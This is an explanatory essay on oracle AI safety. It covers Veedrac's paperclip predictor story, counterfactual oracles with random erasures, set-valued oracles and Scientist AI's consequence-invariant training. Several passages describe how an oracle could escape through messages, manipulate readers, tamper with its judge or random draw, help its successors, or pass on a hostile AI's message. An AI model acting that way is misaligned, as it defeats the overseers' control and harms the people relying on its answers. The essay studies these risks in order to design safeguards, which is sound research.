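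One commenter proposed exploiting this by prompting a future model with the opening of an AI safety textbook dated 2067 and attributed to Yudkowsky. The model would try to write what he would have written, which is unlikely to contain anything that destroys the world. Another commenter answered that nobody disputes that safe prompts exist, and that the hard part is proving there are no unsafe ones. A model that can write a textbook from 2067 may also already be dangerous. Yudkowsky similarly objected that predicting text about deep reasoning well enough requires the general abilities that people were hoping to avoid.

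Imitation therefore protects people best when they want something other people already know how to do. It protects them less when they generate many proposals and select strictly by score, because the winner can be quite unlike what the model usually writes. How unusual the winner is depends on how rare harmful proposals were before selection.

### The text predictor and the paperclips

Veedrac's *Optimality is the tiger, and agents are its teeth* (2022) uses a story to argue that the searcher needs no goals. Veedrac was responding to the blogger Scott Alexander, who had noted in *Practically a Book Review*, an essay about the Yudkowsky debate, that both sides used "consequentialist" to mean "agent-like". Veedrac wanted to show that something can be one without being the other.

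In the story, a developer has built a text predictor with better intuition than any human. It has no wants, keeps no memory between calls, and can do in each call roughly what a person can think through in ten seconds. It has no information about the date or its user. The developer asks for the best way to get lots of paperclips by tomorrow, and the model suggests buying them online. The developer asks for a better way, and the model returns a short script to run.

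The script first queries the model for a list of ideas for getting paperclips. For each idea, it queries the model again for code to carry it out, then runs whatever code comes back. The model could have written this script without an ulterior motive, because programs can call language models, language models can write simple programs, and combining the two is a plausible way to get a lot of paperclips. The developer reads the script, sees that it would run code nobody has looked at, and orders the paperclips online instead.

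Veedrac then describes what might have happened otherwise. The script might have crashed. (As printed, it misspells a variable, so every request for code would contain an empty suggestion.) It might have sent thousands of emails or placed a dozen orders with Amazon. Or one of the calls might have produced a better-coordinated version of the script, whose own calls improved it again. In this scenario, a tree of programs spreads across every computer it can reach, sets up a shared database and shuts down its less efficient branches. All the improvement takes place in the programs around the model, which never gets any smarter.

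The crash and the emails are easy to believe. The runaway version needs a long series of things to go right, and they all do because the story is fiction. Programs that call a language model in a loop and run its output are now familiar, so the step from text predictor to working agent is easy to imagine. The story provides no evidence about the steps after that.

The example shows how a search for good answers can return an agent. The model has no goal beyond the current reply, but the script puts a goal into every query it sends, makes repeated attempts and can act on the computer. The search selects the script because it is a good answer to the question. Banning the model from calling itself doesn't help much, since it then suggests getting another model and giving it the same instructions. Yudkowsky made a similar point in the debate about a planner that considers only hypothetical situations.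 If someone describes the real world to it as though it were hypothetical, it produces plans for the real world, although nothing inside the planner has changed.

A commenter complained that Veedrac's post presented an intuition as an argument. The commenter said this led to claims that are false on any reasonable definition, such as "agency is orthogonal to optimization power" (that the two are independent). The post doesn't use those words, and its story relies on the opposite. Veedrac expects any sufficiently good answer-finder to use agents, because they are the most accessible tool with enough reach to destroy humanity. The post claims only that the thing doing the searching and the thing with the goal can be different, and the objection doesn't refute that.

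But the objection does bear on how good a searcher without goals can become. Ngo expected that training could produce a system that had no goals about the world but was far better than humans at proving theorems. Yudkowsky replied that human mathematics is full of goals, since mathematicians prove smaller theorems on the way to larger ones, and that a system that could do this generally would be close to one that could pursue other things. He compared it to training a system to drive red cars. In principle someone could make one that can't drive blue cars, but the first one that training produces will probably drive both. He admitted that he had trouble explaining his confidence, and Ngo remained unconvinced. Veedrac's story can't help decide between them because it assumes a capable predictor with no goals.

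### Searching a model and searching the world

Searching over written plans does not affect the things the plans describe. Like the search through the spreadsheet of rocks in *Search-in-Territory vs Search-in-Map*, it runs on a model of those things. A hiker with a map can see from the bunched contour lines that a route goes over a cliff and reject it without walking it, whereas a hiker without a map has to find the cliff by walking. Wentworth makes the general point that alternatives to what actually happens exist only in a model.

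Searching a model instead of the world introduces new errors. Measurements may be too coarse, and someone may corrupt the data or match the winning entry to the wrong rock in the pile. Search in the world does not require assuming that the data and the match are correct, and Wentworth notes that many feedback controllers work well even when the designer's model of the system is slightly wrong. A commenter added that people can only use a model to answer questions about what its maker chose to record, so a spreadsheet of rock weights would not help them find the most beautiful rock.

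This last problem can be serious for plans. If the water company's model includes each landowner's probability of signing, but not what the landowners will do when they discover the flood maps, the company will overrate the secretive plan. A wide search will tend to find plans whose drawbacks are mostly missing from the model, because nothing the model leaves out can count against a plan.

Scoring a plan in a model does not affect the world, as long as the scoring is only calculation. But Bostrom had already warned that a sophisticated search might have to manage itself, for instance by deciding what to investigate next, and might then start to behave like an agent. A commenter on the debate gave the example of a system working on a difficult design. It may decide to read an article to understand boron chemistry better, which nobody would object to, but it may also decide to seize more computing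 power for the same purpose. The commenter knew of no way to build a powerful system that would reliably make only the first sort of decision.

Nate Soares, an AI safety researcher who moderated the debate, thought that some readers would still see a gap between a planner, which describes plans that would work if somebody executed them, and an agent, which executes them. Yudkowsky agreed that the two differ, and said that a planner concerned only with hypothetical situations might be noticeably less dangerous, if anyone could build one. But he thought people overrated the gap, because such a planner is "only one line of outer shell command away" from an agent.

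In Veedrac's script, a single command runs the code that the model returns. The script carries out every idea on its list without scoring them first, so this command makes the process a search in the world, and a terrible idea can do more than waste computing time. Nobody is left to decline a plan, and any error in the model's picture of the world has real effects. If results also feed back into the next round of ideas, the loop becomes a controller, like the chess program in *Selection vs Control*.

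Long tasks may be difficult to plan entirely on paper, because a complete plan has to cover whatever might happen along the way. If a research project consists of 20 experiments, and each can come out in ten ways that call for different next steps, a full plan would need up to 10²⁰ branches. In chess, with about 35 possible moves a turn, a plan that covers every sequence of ten replies by the opponent would need about 35¹⁰ branches, or nearly 3 quadrillion.

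A commenter on *What's Up With Confusingly Pervasive Goal Directedness?* argued that an oracle asked for a plan of this kind could respond in three ways. It could report that it found no plan or ran out of time and memory, which doesn't help. It could return a plan that involves running some reasoning system while the work goes on, and then the safety of the whole project would depend on that system. Or it could ask for new observations at every step and return one action at a time, which would make it a controller that communicates in text.

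There may be ways around this problem. The same commenter thought it plausible that brute trial and error at high speed could cure cancer without such a plan. Others argued about whether rules could compress the branches, as they do in chess books, where "capture toward the center" covers a great many positions. One of them was confident that a beginner with a chess book written by God would still lose to Magnus Carlsen, while another thought that a perfect book might teach concepts nobody has yet thought of. Their disagreement matters beyond chess because it is about how much skill a document can transfer to its reader. If a document can transfer a lot, written plans would be more useful, but they would also give people more power to do harm.

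### Reading a plan before anyone carries it out

Veedrac's developer reads the script and, within a few moments, decides not to run it. Veedrac grants that this obvious defence shows something. Declining would presumably have been harder if an intelligent agent had been trying to get the developer to run the code. A search that scored plans by whether reviewers accept them would create some of the same pressure.

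Raemon considers a researcher who says they will simply inspect the plans and throw out the unfriendly ones. Raemon replies that the researcher may not be able to tell which plans are unfriendly, and may have to read a great many before finding a good one. To see how the two problems combine, suppose a reviewer approves every acceptable plan and catches 99 of every 100 harmful ones. If one proposed plan in a thousand is harmful, only about one approved plan in 100,000 will be. If instead only one proposed plan in a thousand is acceptable, the reviewer will read 91 plans on average before approving one, and the approved plan will have about a 91 per cent chance of being harmful.

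The same reviewer is thus an excellent safeguard in the good case and almost useless in the bad one. Wentworth believes that plans for hard goals fall into the bad case. In his view, most plans don't work at all, and most of those that do are unfriendly. He says people instead imagine that if they asked an oracle for 100 plans, perhaps half would be reasonable. The good case is more realistic when the plans come from a model that imitates people and concern a task that people already do.

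A reviewer's 99 per cent also depends on the kind of plan. A commenter on *Without fundamental advances misalignment and catastrophe* thinks an AI that can build a fusion rocket is dangerous unless its makers take unusual precautions. The commenter thinks an AI that can design one is probably not dangerous, as long as the design rests on general principles and the AI has not tuned it tightly to produce some exact effect in the world. The person who replied agreed that the danger may come from AIs that try to bring about effects in the world, and said the difficulty is keeping an AI's optimisation within bounds.

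The distinction also helps a reviewer. An engineer can check a bridge design because the principles that make it stand up apply to every bridge and can be tested separately. But if a plan for the reservoir works only because the company visits the landowners in a particular order and says a particular sentence to each, the reviewer has no general principle to explain why it works. The reviewer could reject every plan that nobody can explain, which would be safer but would sometimes rule out the only plans that work.

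When a task needs the oracle to see results before giving the next step, the reviewer has to approve many small steps instead of one document, each without knowing what the later ones will be. As with the pharmacist's medicines, steps that are safe separately can be dangerous together. Reading also takes time that an automatic system would not need, so whoever runs the project always has a reason to remove the reviewer, particularly after a few hundred harmless steps.

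Review also has limits when nobody has made a mistake. After the paperclip script, Veedrac's developer accepts only advice about building a factory. The model helps invent self-replicating nanotechnology, which the developer fully controls, but the resulting machine could kill everyone if somebody sent it the wrong string of bits. The developer abandons that factory and asks for help with ordinary technology. The model improves computers so much that AI becomes easier to build, and somebody else builds a dangerous system.

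In both cases the plan does what the reviewer expected. The harm comes from what the result lets other people do, and a human engineer who invented the same things would create the same problem. To catch it, the reviewer would have to ask what else someone could do with the finished product, and the plan may contain no information about that.

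## Oracles that answer as if nobody will read the answer

Because people act on predictions, a prediction can be unsafe even though nobody has to carry it out as they would a plan. If an oracle that everyone trusts announces one morning that a company's shares will be worthless by evening, investors will sell, customers will order elsewhere, and the company may well fail. The announcement would then have helped cause the failure, much as an order to sell would have.

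Self-fulfilling forecasts of this kind don't require an AI. *Price as Focal Point* (2026), an analysis of prediction markets, describes how a public forecast can change people's behaviour in ways that make the forecast outcome more likely. A forecast can also make its outcome less likely, as when supporters of a candidate who seems certain to win stay at home. Nobody knows how large these effects are, partly because it is hard to find out what would have happened without the public forecast.

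Armstrong and O'Rourke consider an extreme case in which the oracle outputs e, the message that gets it released and earns it the most reward. In their model, the box is perfect, so the oracle can only choose an output. But e could be a bribe, a threat, or an ordinary-looking answer whose effects lead somebody to open the box several steps later. They deliberately assume the worst because nobody knows how capable such systems will become or how easily people can be manipulated, and a design that is safe in the hardest case should also be safe in easier ones. According to *Risks and mitigation strategies for Oracle AI*, people would remain vulnerable to traps and social engineering, though oracles are still "strictly safer" than general AIs.

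### Scoring only the answers that nobody reads

Designers could remove the motive to manipulate by switching the oracle off before anyone reads its answer, but this would also remove the reward for accuracy. Armstrong and O'Rourke's counterfactual oracle restores that reward by hiding a small, randomly chosen share of the answers from everyone and scoring only those. They call hiding an answer an erasure, written E.

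| | Erasure (rare) | No erasure (usual) |
|---|---|---|
| Who receives the answer | An automated judge | The people who asked |
| When the oracle's episode ends | After the judge has compared the answer with what happened | Before anyone reads the answer |
| Reward | S(F, o) | 0 |

Here F is the quantity in question, such as a company's share price in three months, o is the oracle's answer, and S(F, o) is a score for accuracy. In one line, the reward is

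R = I_E S(F, o),

where I_E is 1 if an erasure happens and 0 otherwise. Message e no longer pays. If people read it, the oracle's episode has already ended with a reward of zero. If an erasure hides it, the judge treats it as an estimate of the share price, and a very bad one.

The score must make the oracle's honest estimate its best answer. A proper scoring rule does this because its expected value is highest when o equals E(F), the expected value of F. (E alone stands for the erasure.) The usual example is the negative squared error, S = −(F − o)². If a company has a 40 per cent chance of earning 10 and a 60 per cent chance of earning nothing, its expected profit is 4. The average penalty is then 0.6 × 16 + 0.4 × 36 = 24 for the answer 4, and 40 for the answer 0. A penalty equal to the absolute error, |F − o|, would not work, because it would average 4 for the answer 0 and 4.8 for the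 honest answer.

This calculation takes for granted that the answer leaves F alone. In general, the average squared error of an answer is

Var(F) + (E(F) − o)²,

where the variance Var(F) measures how uncertain F is. If nobody hears the answer, only the second term depends on o, and the oracle does best by answering E(F). If people read the answer and react, the first term can depend on o too, and the oracle can lower its penalty by making the world easier to predict. For example, if announcing a profit of zero were certain to ruin the company, the answer 0 would cost nothing, while the honest answer costs 24 even when nobody reacts to it.

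Rubi and Johannes, who analysed oracles in an AI safety research programme, regard this incentive as a major danger of scoring oracles on accuracy. They point out that life is chaotic, so the most predictable worlds may be ones in which all humans are dead.

Armstrong and O'Rourke's reward removes the incentive. The oracle's expected reward is

Pr(E) × E(S(F, o) | E).

A random draw decides which answers to hide, so the oracle cannot change Pr(E), the probability of erasure. When an answer is erased, nobody reads it, so E(F | E, o) = E(F | E) for every answer o. With a proper scoring rule, the oracle therefore does best by answering E(F | E), the expected value of F given erasure.

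Selecting the cases where an event happened usually gives a different result from making it happen. Here the results match, because nothing about the company or the question influences the draw. The erased cases are a fair sample of what would happen if people hid every answer.

The design removes feedback from the outcomes of answers that people have read. Releasing an answer can still affect the world, since people read and act on nearly every one, but that effect no longer influences which answer the oracle returns. If people's reactions changed and all else stayed equal, the oracle would give the same answer, so its choice does not steer the world. Scoring can also still affect the world, because the judge is a real machine that receives the oracle's output.

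### Twenty-six fictional companies

Armstrong and O'Rourke tried the design by training a small neural network, with one hidden layer of 128 neurons, to predict the profits of 26 fictional companies. When an erasure hid the prediction, company i earned 26 − i, so the first company earned 25 and the last earned nothing. When the public saw the prediction, the company earned 70 per cent of that amount plus 60 per cent of the network's prediction.

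Company 20 earns 6 if nobody hears a prediction. Different announcements would have these effects:

| Announced profit | Profit that follows | Error |
|---|---|---|
| 6 | 0.7 × 6 + 0.6 × 6 = 7.8 | 1.8 |
| 7.8 | 0.7 × 6 + 0.6 × 7.8 = 8.88 | 1.08 |
| 10.5 | 0.7 × 6 + 0.6 × 10.5 = 10.5 | 0 |

Only a prediction of 10.5 comes true once announced. An oracle that learned from the answers people read would have an incentive to move towards 10.5, but the counterfactual oracle learns only from erased answers and settles on 6.

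In the experiment, the network's squared error went to zero on erased answers but not on the answers people read, because it kept predicting the profit each company would make if no prediction were announced. By the formula, when people read its answers, a perfectly trained network would miss each company's actual profit by 30 per cent of its unannounced profit. If people asked about all the companies equally often, the mean squared error would be about 19, or a typical miss of 4.4 in a market where the average unannounced profit is 12.5.

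Both results follow from the rules of the market, and a network this small could not have manipulated anyone. The experiment illustrates a drawback of the design but does not test its safety.

*Oracles, sequence predictors, and self-confirming predictions* (Armstrong, 2019) showed that the counterfactual part of the design does not need a reward. In this version, a predictor receives a series of observations and predicts the next one. Its operators add a marker to the record whenever they erase a prediction, and they always ask for the best prediction assuming the marker is about to appear. They can also ask for the prediction without that assumption, and the difference between the two indicates how far an announcement could move the outcome. For company 20, the two predictions would be 6 and 10.5.

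### Questions that survive an announcement

Heitzig (2026), in *Unbiased Canonical Set-Valued Oracles via Lattice Theory*, objects that a counterfactual answer assumes nobody will read it, which is false once somebody does. If the outcome depends on what the reader comes to believe, the answer describes a situation the reader was never in. He prefers answers that remain correct after people have heard them, although a question may have several such answers.

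His objection is strong for company 20, whose investors want to know what it will actually earn, but much weaker for warnings. An engineer who asks whether a dam will burst wants to know what will happen if nobody does anything. The answer "yes" is useful even though the repairs it prompts will make it false.

For many other questions the problem never arises. An announcement about tomorrow's weather does not change the weather, and an announcement about which of 50 molecules binds most tightly to a protein does not change the chemistry. The questions that Armstrong and O'Rourke recommend for the low-bandwidth oracle form a wider class, which they call "top answer preserving". Let L be the list of permitted answers, including a blank answer ∅. The condition is that

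argmax E(R(o′) | o = ∅) = argmax E(R(o′)),

where argmax picks out the answer o′ in L with the highest expected reward. In words, the best answer if the oracle stays silent is still the best answer if the oracle speaks. For these questions, an oracle whose answers people read would give the same answer as a counterfactual one.

A question can have this property even if announcing the answer has a large effect. If an oracle names the novel that was already going to sell the most copies this year, the publicity will increase the novel's lead. The oracle would still have named the right novel, though any sales figure it gave would be too low.

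In the toy market, the question of which company will earn the most, and how much, does not have the property. Company 11 would earn 15 if nobody mentioned it. If an oracle named it as the top company with a profit of 26.25, it would earn 26.25, which is more than the 25 that company 1 earns when nobody mentions it. By the same arithmetic, the oracle could name any of the first eleven companies and be right. A counterfactual oracle would always name company 1.

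### The judge has to be out of reach

The argument for the design assumes that the judge only measures. In *Counterfactual Oracles = online supervised learning with random selection of training episodes*, Wei Dai described the design in machine learning terms. The outcome serves as a training label, and the oracle must not influence it. The oracle's answer therefore stays in protected storage until the judge compares it with the outcome, using a simple measure of distance. Dai at first thought that this ruled out both cheating and self-fulfilling predictions.

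A commenter replied that the comparison runs on a physical machine, which a capable system might tamper with. If the solution is to make the machine very hard to hack, the problem is the same as building a perfect box. Dai asked whether the risk was at least much smaller than if people produced the labels after seeing the oracle's answers. That seems right, but Armstrong and O'Rourke wanted a design that would be safe with an arbitrarily intelligent oracle, not just one with less risk.

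Dai then noticed that training could produce either a model that minimises the distance between its answer and the outcome or one that minimises the number the judge computes. The two behave identically in every episode without tampering, so training cannot favour one over the other. Even the first model could gain by breaking out of its box and changing the outcome. The design needs a model that minimises the distance while treating the outcome as something it cannot influence, even if it could. Dai called this "a rather unnatural kind of agent" and concluded that the problem was harder than he had thought.

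The random draw needs as much protection as the judge. Under the squared-error rule, a judged answer scores zero at best and usually less, while an answer that people read scores exactly zero, so an oracle that could influence the draw would do better by making sure people read its answer. Adding a constant to the score for judged answers could raise it above zero, but the oracle would then do better by causing erasures.

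### What the erased cases have to supply

An erasure is useful only if the judge can find out the right answer without the oracle's help. Armstrong and O'Rourke give the example of asking whether a medical treatment will work. The oracle's answer is informative only if somebody tests the treatment after an erasure. If erasures hide one answer in a hundred, a hospital that asks a hundred such questions should expect to run about one trial without seeing the oracle's answer. Staff might save money by giving the judge an expert's guess instead, but the oracle would then learn to predict that guess.

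*Contest* uses a commitment to make its funding question checkable for a counterfactual oracle. The funder promises that, after an erasure, it will pick two AI safety teams at random, fund both for a year and compare them. It then asks the oracle which team would most consistently beat a randomly chosen rival. One entrant proposed asking for the best posts that would appear on a research forum over some future period, and having a program score the answer by its similarity to the posts people actually wrote. These answers can run to many pages, which is more than a low-bandwidth oracle could give. But a program that compares essays is more complicated than a subtraction, and the entrant acknowledged that an oracle might produce text that attacks the program.

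Learning is also slow, since the oracle learns only from erased answers. If one answer in a hundred is erased, collecting 500 of them takes about 50,000 questions. Meanwhile, people read the output of a half-trained system, and critics of the design saw a danger that it might hit on an escape message while trying things out. Others replied that this is very unlikely to happen at random. If one message in a billion is harmful, the rate used earlier for short lists, 50,000 random messages would have about a one in 20,000 chance of including a harmful one. The risk is higher if the oracle already writes fluent text.

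The critics also thought that giving zero reward for every answer people read might mistrain the oracle. An easy fix is to skip the learning step for those answers. Designers could train the oracle on past data first and use the erasures only to keep it up to date.

One critic then asked what was left of the idea, since training a model and then using it is ordinary practice. The difference is that the random draw takes place after the oracle has answered, so any question may turn out to be a training question, and the oracle cannot behave well only in training. Historical data does not provide this safeguard. In old records, no prediction by the oracle ever changed an outcome, and Rubi and Johannes point out that such records fit both an oracle that predicts the world with its announcement and one that predicts the world without it. Erasures resolve this ambiguity in favour of the second,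 at least for the questions people ask.

### More than one oracle

Armstrong and O'Rourke warn against putting the same question to a second oracle after an erasure. If an erasure hides the first oracle's prediction for company 20, and impatient investors then get the answer 6 from a second oracle, the company earns 7.8. The judge then teaches the first oracle to answer 7.8. The investors wanted E(F | E₁, E₂), the expected profit if both answers stay hidden, but the first oracle learns E(F | E₁), which includes the second oracle's influence.

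Rubi and Johannes expect this to happen because people want answers to all their questions and will ask again in other words. One suggestion was for the oracle to assume that an erasure will hide all its future answers as well as the current one. But if one answer in a hundred is erased, the chance of five erasures in a row is one in ten billion. People who had received only blanks might behave strangely, and the oracle would base every answer on a world where they did.

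The people asking one oracle may not control the other. Rubi and Johannes imagine that OpenAI and DeepMind each ask their own counterfactual oracle about semiconductor prices. Each oracle answers as though nobody would see its own forecast, but it accounts for people seeing the other one. For company 20 in the toy market, if the public reacted the same way to either forecast, each oracle would learn to answer 4.2 plus 60 per cent of the other's answer. Both can do this only by answering 10.5, the self-fulfilling answer that the design is meant to avoid.

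A commenter on Dai's post noted that the owners could prevent this by sharing one random draw, so that the same erasure hides both answers. With separate draws, each with a one-in-a-hundred chance of erasure, both answers would stay hidden only once in 10,000 questions. A shared draw requires rivals to cooperate, and it does not help against public forecasts from people or older software.

### What training leaves undetermined

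Even with a single oracle and a perfect judge, a system can predict the right hypothetical world and still have other aims. Rubi and Johannes compare such a system to someone asked who would win a fight between Harry Potter and Superman. The person knows the fight is fictional but may still choose the answer that will impress their friends. Rubi and Johannes think a counterfactual oracle is safer than an ordinary one only to the extent that it ignores the effects of its answers, and that training on erased answers does not guarantee this.

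Like the low-bandwidth oracle, the counterfactual oracle has to be episodic and ignore later rewards. An oracle that maximised its total accuracy would prefer a rapid stream of easy questions, and one that minimised its total error would prefer to be asked nothing more. Either could score well throughout training and then give slightly worse answers to bring about the outcome it prefers.

There are reasons to hope that training will avoid such oracles. In the discussion under Dai's post, the participants broadly agreed that gradient descent, the standard method of adjusting a network in small steps to reduce its error, has no obvious way to reward a model for giving up present accuracy for later gains. A method that keeps successful models and replaces failures can reward this, since a model that makes its later tests easier will tend to survive. One participant also thought it plausible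 that a model with longer-term aims would be simpler and that training would find it for that reason. Rubi and Johannes think it at least plausible that many training procedures produce oracles that aim only at the current answer, but they know of no way to verify this or to make it more likely.

They also give a reason to expect honest estimates. To maximise its score, an oracle would have to work out the probability of each outcome and then calculate which report would score highest. An oracle that reports its estimates can skip the second calculation, and under a proper scoring rule it does just as well in training. Honest reporting is therefore the simpler policy, although training may not find the simplest policy.

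Critics also worried that an oracle run repeatedly might try to help its successors escape, since a sufficiently intelligent system would understand that a nearly identical one will face a similar question tomorrow. The reply was that an oracle with no interest in its successor's reward has no reason to help. This fails if the oracle treats its own choice as evidence of what its copies choose, because each copy could then expect to benefit from a policy of helping the others.

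### Messages from a hostile AI

An honest oracle can still pass on something dangerous, because the hypothetical world it describes may contain other agents. In one version of this problem, which Dai calls "Reward Takeover on Real Earth", the oracle predicts that a hostile AI or an unfriendly government will gain control of its training signal before the judge scores the answer. Its best answer is then whatever the hostile party would reward.

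In the discussion under *Contest*, one entrant suggested asking the oracle to predict the most useful message that the asker would write a week later, looking back on the week's events. The message could include lottery numbers, scientific papers or the locations of disasters. The entrant then realized that if a hostile AI took over during a week in which the oracle stayed silent, the AI could write the message itself. An accurate oracle would predict the AI's message, and people would read it in a world where the takeover had not happened.

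A takeover could be quite unlikely and still determine the oracle's answer. Armstrong and O'Rourke describe a reward for an oracle that names the most probable value of some quantity and its probability. Under a quadratic scoring rule, naming a value of probability p earns an expected score of p², so the oracle does best by naming the most probable value. People could write next week's message in countless ways, and each exact wording might have a probability below one in a million. If a takeover had a 1 per cent chance, and the hostile AI would always send the same text, that text would be at least 10,000 times as probable as any human message, and the oracle would always return it.

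One reply is that the hostile AI has to want to send the message. It has already won in the world where it writes, so it would be making an effort to help something like itself in a world that, from its point of view, never came about. Whether it would do so depends on how it makes decisions, which is hard to predict. Another participant thought the conclusion that nobody should use such oracles was too strong, since they might still be the best option in some circumstances.

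In the worst version, a hostile AI that takes over in ten years can write the message that an oracle predicts a week earlier, which can shape the message that another oracle predicts a week before that, and so on back to the present. The participants found that they could prevent this if, after an erasure in a question that reaches N days ahead, everyone stops using oracles for N days and insurance against erasures covers the cost. The hypothetical world then contains no oracle answers that could carry a message further back.

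With the pause, the only hostile AIs that pose a threat are those that could take over within the N days of a single question. An oracle predicting next week's message therefore faces much less risk than one predicting the message a decade from now, but the longer forecast is usually more valuable.

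## Choosing among answers that would each come true

Heitzig objects that a counterfactual oracle describes the wrong world for anyone who reads its answer. He does not try to stop answers from influencing people, because people consult an oracle to act on its answers. He worries that several possible answers might each still be correct after people heard it, so the oracle would have to pick one.

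Suppose f(p) is the probability of an event once people have heard the oracle announce p. An answer p is self-consistent if f(p) = p. In Heitzig's example, a founder asks how likely her startup is to succeed, and her investors will read the answer too. The answer affects how hard everyone works and how much money the startup raises. Announcing 0.1, 0.8 or 0.9 would make that number the true probability. But 0.8 is unstable, because announcing a slightly lower number would make the true probability lower than that number.

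All three answers would be accurate, so the oracle can't use accuracy to choose among them. Whatever does determine its choice, whether a hidden goal or an accident of training, also determines whether the founder will probably succeed or probably fail.

### Announcing a set of probabilities

Heitzig's remedy is for the oracle to announce a set of probabilities, such as "0.1 or 0.4", determined by a rule fixed in advance. The rule needs a definition of self-consistency for sets. It is not enough to require that, once people have heard the set, the event's probability is one of its members. The set containing only 0.1 and the set containing only 0.9 both meet this requirement, so the oracle would still have to choose. The set of all probabilities from 0 to 1 always meets it but gives the founder no information.

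A stronger requirement takes account of what people may do with a set. Someone who hears "0.1 or 0.4" may decide to believe 0.4 and act on that. They may also disregard the whole answer, as if the oracle had stayed silent. Let C be the announced set, let C′ be whatever remains after a reader crosses out none, some or all of its members, and let f(C′) be the probability of the event if people act on C′. Collecting the results of every possible crossing-out gives a new set:

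F(C) = { f(C′) : C′ ⊆ C }.

Heitzig calls C strongly self-consistent if F(C) = C. No way of narrowing such an answer can make it false, and each probability in it results from some way of narrowing it. The oracle has to announce the smallest such set, the least fixed point of F. Adding members to C adds ways of narrowing it, so F(C) never loses a member when C grows. The Knaster-Tarski theorem guarantees that any such operator has a least fixed point.

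A simplified version of the founder's example is small enough to work through by hand.

| What the oracle announces | The founder's chance of success |
|---|---|
| Nothing | 0.4 |
| 0.4 | 0.1 |
| 0.1 | 0.1 |
| 0.1 or 0.4 | 0.1 |
| 0.9 | 0.9 |

The process starts with the empty set, which gives people no prediction to act on. The result is 0.4, so the next set is {0.4}. A reader of {0.4} can keep the number, which leads to 0.1, or cross it out, which leads to 0.4 again, so the next set is {0.1, 0.4}. A reader of that set can keep both numbers, either one, or neither, and every choice leads to 0.1 or 0.4. No new number appears, so the process stops and the oracle announces "0.1 or 0.4".

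The oracle makes no choices in constructing the smallest self-consistent set. Every self-consistent set must contain 0.4, because a reader can always ignore the answer. A set that contains 0.4 must also contain 0.1, because that is the result when people believe 0.4. Nothing requires 0.9, so the smallest set omits it. If an announcement cannot affect the event, f is constant and the smallest set contains only the ordinary forecast.

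The method also works when no single number is self-consistent. Suppose a dam has a 90 per cent chance of bursting if nobody repairs it and a 5 per cent chance if engineers do, and the engineers repair it only if they hear a high figure. Announcing 90 per cent prompts the repairs, and announcing 5 per cent leaves the dam unrepaired, so either announcement would be wrong. The smallest self-consistent set is "5 or 90 per cent".

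### What the founder loses

"5 or 90 per cent" is a poor warning because it leaves out that the lower figure depends on the repairs. The engineers would do better with a counterfactual oracle that predicted the dam would burst.

The sets can also be irregular. In the full version of the founder's example, Heitzig gives a formula for her chance of success after any announcement, and assumes that an ambiguous one moves that chance back towards 0.4, its value if the oracle stays silent. The smallest set then contains every number from 0.10 to about 0.26, plus isolated points up to 0.40. Finding such sets can also take a lot of computation, because a set of 20 numbers has more than a million subsets.

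Allowing only unbroken ranges makes this easier. Heitzig proves a result for cases where higher announcements never lead to lower outcomes, small changes in an announcement have small effects, and people's reaction to a range always lies between their reactions to the numbers in it. The answer then runs from the baseline, which is what would happen if the oracle said nothing, to the value people would reach by asking repeatedly. For company 20 in the toy market, the range is from 6, its profit if nobody hears a prediction, to the self-fulfilling 10.5. The counterfactual oracle reports only the bottom of this range, and an oracle that gives a self-fulfilling number reports only the top.

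For the founder, repeated announcements would go from 0.40 to 0.31, 0.23 and 0.17 and eventually settle at 0.10. Under the same assumptions, the oracle would tell her "0.10 to 0.40", so she would not learn that 0.90 was possible. Heitzig thinks this omission is right, since someone who starts at the baseline will not reach 0.90. But he also offers a variant that includes every self-consistent number, which gives her a range of 0.10 to 0.90.

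That wider range does not favor any of the three outcomes and gives the founder little information. If she took it at face value, her chance would be about 0.41, almost the same as before she asked. But it leaves the choice to her. If she and her investors settle on 0.9, they will get 0.9 without the oracle having picked it for them.

The narrower rule depends heavily on the baseline, which is the founder's chance without an answer. If the baseline were 0.81, the range would be 0.81 to 0.90. If it were 0.79, the range would be 0.10 to 0.79, because 0.8 is the tipping point between the good outcome and the bad one. An error of 0.02 in the baseline can turn an encouraging answer into a discouraging one.

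A fixed rule still needs honest estimates, because an oracle that skewed its estimates of how people would react could influence which set the rule produces. Heitzig lists how to estimate these reactions as an open question, since only the answer that the oracle gives can be checked against an outcome. Hiding an occasional answer, as the erasure design does, would at least show what happens when people hear nothing, but most of the other reactions would remain guesses.

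### Training that ignores consequences

The Scientist AI project tries to get honest estimates through training. *Safety from Honesty in a Disinterested AI Predictor* (Bengio, Richardson and colleagues, 2026) describes a system built around a predictor that takes a statement and returns the probability that it is true. Its training data distinguishes measurements and proofs from things that people have said. "The Earth is flat" enters the data only as a record that somebody wrote it, and the predictor has to estimate how likely the claim is to be true.

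The target of training is the Bayesian posterior, the probabilities that follow from updating a broad starting distribution P₀ on a fixed dataset Dₙ:

Pₙ(·) = P₀(· | Dₙ).

This target may be wrong if the data are poor, but it does not favor answers for their effects on what people do. A summary of Wiblin's interview with Bengio compares the predictor to a weather model that doesn't care what the weather is. The comparison describes the aim well, but the weather does not react to forecasts, so a weather model never has to choose between several forecasts that would each come true if issued.

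LawZero, the organisation developing the system, illustrates the harder case in *The Case for Scientist AI* with a footballer who plays for Brazil and wants to predict the World Cup correctly. He can forecast that Brazil will lose and then throw the game. The project's safeguard is consequence-invariant training, which forbids rewarding, ranking or keeping a candidate predictor because of what its released answers cause, or what anyone expects or wants them to cause.

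This rules out reinforcement learning on the effects of answers, and also some ordinary engineering. Labs save many versions of a model during training and keep the best one. Suppose a lab has two versions that fit the past equally well and tries each on 1,000 founders like Heitzig's. One version gives every founder a forecast of 0.8, and the other gives every founder 0.1. Both forecasts come true, so about 800 startups succeed in the first group and about 100 in the second.

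If announcing a probability p makes it the true success rate, the forecast's average squared error is p(1 − p). The error is 0.16 for the optimistic version, which announces 0.8, and 0.09 for the pessimistic one, which announces 0.1, because a success rate of 0.1 makes outcomes easier to predict. A lab that keeps the version with the smaller error will keep the one whose founders mostly failed. The lab's choice produces this result even if neither version prefers failure. Repeating this outcome feedback over many generations would favour predictors whose answers make the world more predictable.

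Bengio and colleagues therefore allow a lab to compare saved versions only by measures computed from the fixed dataset. The lab may add later observations, including the effects of released answers, to the data for a future training run as ordinary records. The rule is hard to follow because whoever runs the system will want to judge it by its track record. It also binds only the developer, so customers could bring back the same selection pressure if they abandon forecasters with high error and the next generation is modeled on the survivors.

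They also state the requirement formally. Roughly, if the starting distribution gives no reason to distinguish two futures, swapping them must not change how training treats a predictor. In their example, a number moves up or down by one at each step, and any released forecast between 25 and 75 per cent for an upward step comes true. A predictor could push the number towards 5 by forecasting 75 per cent whenever the number is below 5 and 25 per cent whenever it is above 5.

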